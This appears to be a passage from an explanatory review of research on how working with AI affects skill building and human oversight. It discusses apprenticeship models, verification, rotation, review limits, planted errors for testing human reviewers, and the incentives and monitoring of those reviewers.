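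They also argue that experts speed up their own replacement, because each correction an expert makes to an AI's work can become training data for the next version. If that happens, an employer who pays for good checking now may have less reason to pay for it later, even though the remaining failures will be the ones that need the most expertise.

### Who learns from whom

Economists have also studied how experts pass on skills that nobody can fully write down. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models people who work first as novices and then as experts. Novices do the routine tasks that machines can't, and each becomes as skilled as the expert they worked for. They would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their future skills, because a lender couldn't repossess those skills. They can pay only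 by accepting low wages or none.

When machines take over more routine tasks, output rises immediately. But each top expert needs fewer novices, so some novices work under less skilled experts instead. Those novices learn less and later have less to teach. Growth can therefore slow even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same, and the later losses can outweigh the immediate gain.

In one of Ide's numerical examples, each working expert has 1.7 novices, and output grows by about 30% from one generation to the next. By the same formula, growth would fall to about 22% if automation reduced the number of novices per expert to 1.5. Growth rises to about 48% when a new technology creates work for novices and each expert has 2.2 of them. Automation can also speed up growth if it saves the best experts so much supervision time that they run more projects and take on more novices in total.

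Ide thinks the evidence so far looks more like displacement, citing 2025 research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in early-career employment in occupations highly exposed to AI. Other studies that Ide cites found gains for younger workers, or little effect on earnings. None of this research shows whether displaced juniors ended up with worse mentors, as the model predicts.

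The basic model also assumes that novices learn equally from every routine task they do for an expert, so it can't show whether juniors working beside a good engineer learn as much from reviewing AI-written code as from writing code. Ide describes a 2025 paper by Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo as a study of whether apprenticeships remain viable with AI. That paper is narrower than Ide's because it follows one expert and one novice rather than how novices move between experts.

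*The Capability Transfer* (2026) suggests a remedy called frontier apprenticeship, in which juniors work unaided on some of the tasks that AI can't yet do. The employer immediately gets lower-quality work. The paper's model probably overstates this drop in quality, because it can't represent an AI tool that helps with the work but makes the learner do the thinking. In an experiment the paper cites, students did more than twice as well with such a tool, and no worse than usual after losing access to it.

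### Why the same AI leads to different skills

Two developers can use the same agent for the same work and end up with different skills. Varone, Bolici and Crowston (2026) try to explain why in *From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning*. They divide work with AI into four phases: framing the problem, prompting, interpreting the output and verifying it. In their account, people learn when something doesn't fit their expectations and they have to work out why, but fluent AI output hides such misfits, so people learn mainly if they look for them.

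Whether they look depends on their "verification intent", meaning both the motivation and the ability to verify. It varies with

- the person, including their expertise and how tired or rushed they are;
- the task, since people check more when a mistake would be serious;
- the system, which may show its uncertainty or present a polished final answer;
- the organisation, which may reward speed or careful criticism.

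Varone and colleagues expect learning to diverge most among people of intermediate skill. Novices often can't recognise an error even when they look for one, and experts check efficiently anyway. People in between can sense that a result is off without knowing why. They learn if they investigate, but learn little if they ask the AI to fix it.

This is plausible but untested. In 16 early interviews, people who used AI to write research software said that checking mattered, and one looked into the code only when the results didn't pass "a sniff test". The interviews can't show that checking builds skill. Varone and colleagues say that verification predicts learning far better than prompting does, but one study they cite for this, the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, didn't measure learning. The explanation may also be partly circular, because verification intent includes the ability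 to verify, which is a large part of expertise.

Crowston and Bolici ask when skill still makes a difference to someone who works with AI. They describe a person who may write the AI's input, then evaluates the output and accepts or edits it. A novice can do nearly as well as an expert if the input is preset and the output is easy to judge and needs little editing. Experts keep or increase their advantage when the output needs careful evaluation and editing. They compare this account with earlier studies.

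| Work | What people did with the AI's output | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-support chats | Judged whether a suggested document was relevant | Novices gained most |
| Coding medical records for billing | Rejected wrong codes and added missing ones | Experienced coders gained most |
| Searching for earlier patents | Added search terms the system had missed | People who had received expert advice |
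| Rating investment funds | Worked the system's reasons into a written report | Junior analysts' explanations suffered most |
| Selling credit cards | Took over the call after AI had screened the customer | Top agents were 2.8 times as likely to sell as the weakest |

Programmers using the assistant GitHub Copilot had to evaluate and edit what it wrote, yet the less experienced ones seemed to gain more from it. That difference was not clearly significant.

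Crowston and Bolici call it deskilling when novices catch up with experts, which can happen without any expert losing a skill. They leave open whether novices who use AI learn to do the job without it. Their model therefore explains when an employer gets more from skilled workers, but not when the work builds skill. It is still relevant to staffing, because a manager whose novices and experts look equally good with AI sees no reason to pay for experts until the AI fails.

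### Unaided work and rotation

The most direct way to keep a skill is to use it. One radiation specialist studied by Ehsan and colleagues outlined tumours and organs on scans by hand in one session a week. Officially the session was a quality check on the AI, but the specialist really used it to stay in practice. Other specialists wanted the hospital to use the time AI saved for manual practice and peer review, while its board wanted a 20% rise in productivity. Ehsan and colleagues didn't measure whether the weekly session preserved any skill.

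The US Federal Aviation Administration took the same approach in 2013 by urging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. But Casner and colleagues found that, of the skills they tested, their pilots had kept hand flying best, so more useful advice for a developer would be to practise tracing faults through the system without AI.

Practising without AI reduces output less than it might seem to if people practise on real work, because the work still gets done, only more slowly. Suppose AI makes a developer 50% more productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves, and the developer works without it for half a day a week. Over a five-day week, output falls from the equivalent of 7.5 days of unaided work to 7.25, or by about 3%. If AI made the developer ten times as productive, the loss would be 9%. As AI improves and the loss grows, an employer might reserve unaided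 practice for the parts of the product where a failure would do the most damage.

Workers can also practise on past failures. *The Capability Transfer* compares this to the training of historians, who learn judgement from decisions people made centuries ago. They reconstruct what somebody knew at the time, try to resist hindsight and compare cases. A developer could read the logs from the first ten minutes of an old outage and, without being told the cause, decide what to check next.

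Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and Varone and colleagues suggest rotation and exercises that people first do by hand. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, people who had just used ChatGPT found the next unaided task boring, so rotating every few weeks may work better than rotating every few hours. The choice of what to rotate probably matters too. A developer who writes part of the payment system in March and reviews changes to it in April knows the code from having written it, while one who moves to a different component each month may never know any of them well. No experiment seems to compare these arrangements for people who oversee agents.

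### Limits on review and named owners

In American medical laboratories, a person who examines cell samples for signs of cancer may legally review no more than 100 slides in 24 hours. This shows that a limit on review is practical where a missed abnormality can be fatal, although it doesn't show that 100 is the right number.

A limit on how much code each person reviews works only if changes have to wait until a person has reviewed them. Otherwise, the extra changes will go through with only an automated reviewer's approval. Output doubled at the company studied by He and colleagues. To keep each reviewer's load the same, the company would have had to find twice as many reviewers or hold back half the changes. Limits are therefore a much greater burden than half a day of practice, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to drop them.

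Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks and splitting a long agent run into shifts among several people. Breaks help people pay attention, but a change of shift can harm understanding because the next person hasn't seen what the agent tried earlier. A handover at the end of a logical unit of work would lose less of that understanding than one in the middle.

A team can have plenty of reviewers and still have nobody who knows the payment queue well. Giving each component a named owner addresses that problem. In a 2011 study of Windows Vista and Windows 7, Christian Bird and colleagues at Microsoft found more failures in components that had many minor contributors, while components with a clear main contributor tended to have fewer. People wrote that code by hand, and difficult components may attract more contributors, so the study doesn't show that naming an owner for AI-written code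 would prevent failures. The owner also has to do more than approve the agent's changes. A second person should know each important component in case the owner leaves, which roughly doubles the work of keeping up with it.

### Planted errors

Airports test security screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If a screener misses one, the system alerts them. Mitchell and colleagues propose testing people who oversee AI agents in the same way. Those who miss errors would take a break, change tasks or get more training.

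Planted errors may improve reviewers' attention as well as measure it. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In later experiments, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones. Errors are also rare in a good agent's work, so occasionally planting some and giving reviewers prompt feedback might help them too. But finding a target in a picture takes less reasoning than finding a wrong assumption in a program, and these experiments didn't test whether people's understanding improved.

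The planted faults have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. A reviewer can catch a plus sign changed to a minus just by reading the code, but has to understand payments to catch a retry that charges the customer twice. The tool must also remove every planted fault, including those reviewers miss, before the code reaches customers.

A few planted errors are not enough to measure one reviewer's skill accurately. A reviewer who catches eight out of ten could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval). If a team catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%, provided its members are similarly good. Planted errors are therefore much better for checking whether a team's reviews work than for ranking its members.

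### Pay and monitoring

A target for merged pull requests, like the one at the company studied by He and colleagues, gives a reviewer a reason to approve quickly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping such targets for overseers and rewarding careful oversight. They also want an agent's work to be approved by someone who doesn't benefit from its approval. That is difficult in software, where the person who directs the agent usually understands the request best and also wants the feature finished. A company could have that person explain the change to a second reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on when it ships.

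Some evidence suggests that accountability helps. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students use an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from relying on the aid than those accountable for other things or for nothing. This was a short experiment on attention, and it didn't test different kinds of pay. Paying reviewers for each fault they report would probably produce a lot of trivial reports.

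To reward careful review, an employer has to monitor reviewers, which is a form of surveillance. The employer may start timing reviews to find out when people are tired, then use the same records to decide whom to dismiss.

Ehsan and colleagues dealt with this by adding a record of who had changed or accepted an AI treatment plan, when and why. Only clinicians could see it, they could hide their names, and the hospital kept it apart from performance data. The clinicians considered this "safe enough". Some also monitored their own approvals, which doesn't require a manager to see them. One clinician treated three instant approvals in a row as a signal to review a case with the AI switched off.

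An employer who can't see private records can't use them to show customers that its oversight works. If a team is large enough, its combined results on planted errors could provide that evidence without identifying anyone. Workers may also want management to see some records. When the hospital's administrators asked whether each shift needed two physicists, the clinicians used their log to show that it did.
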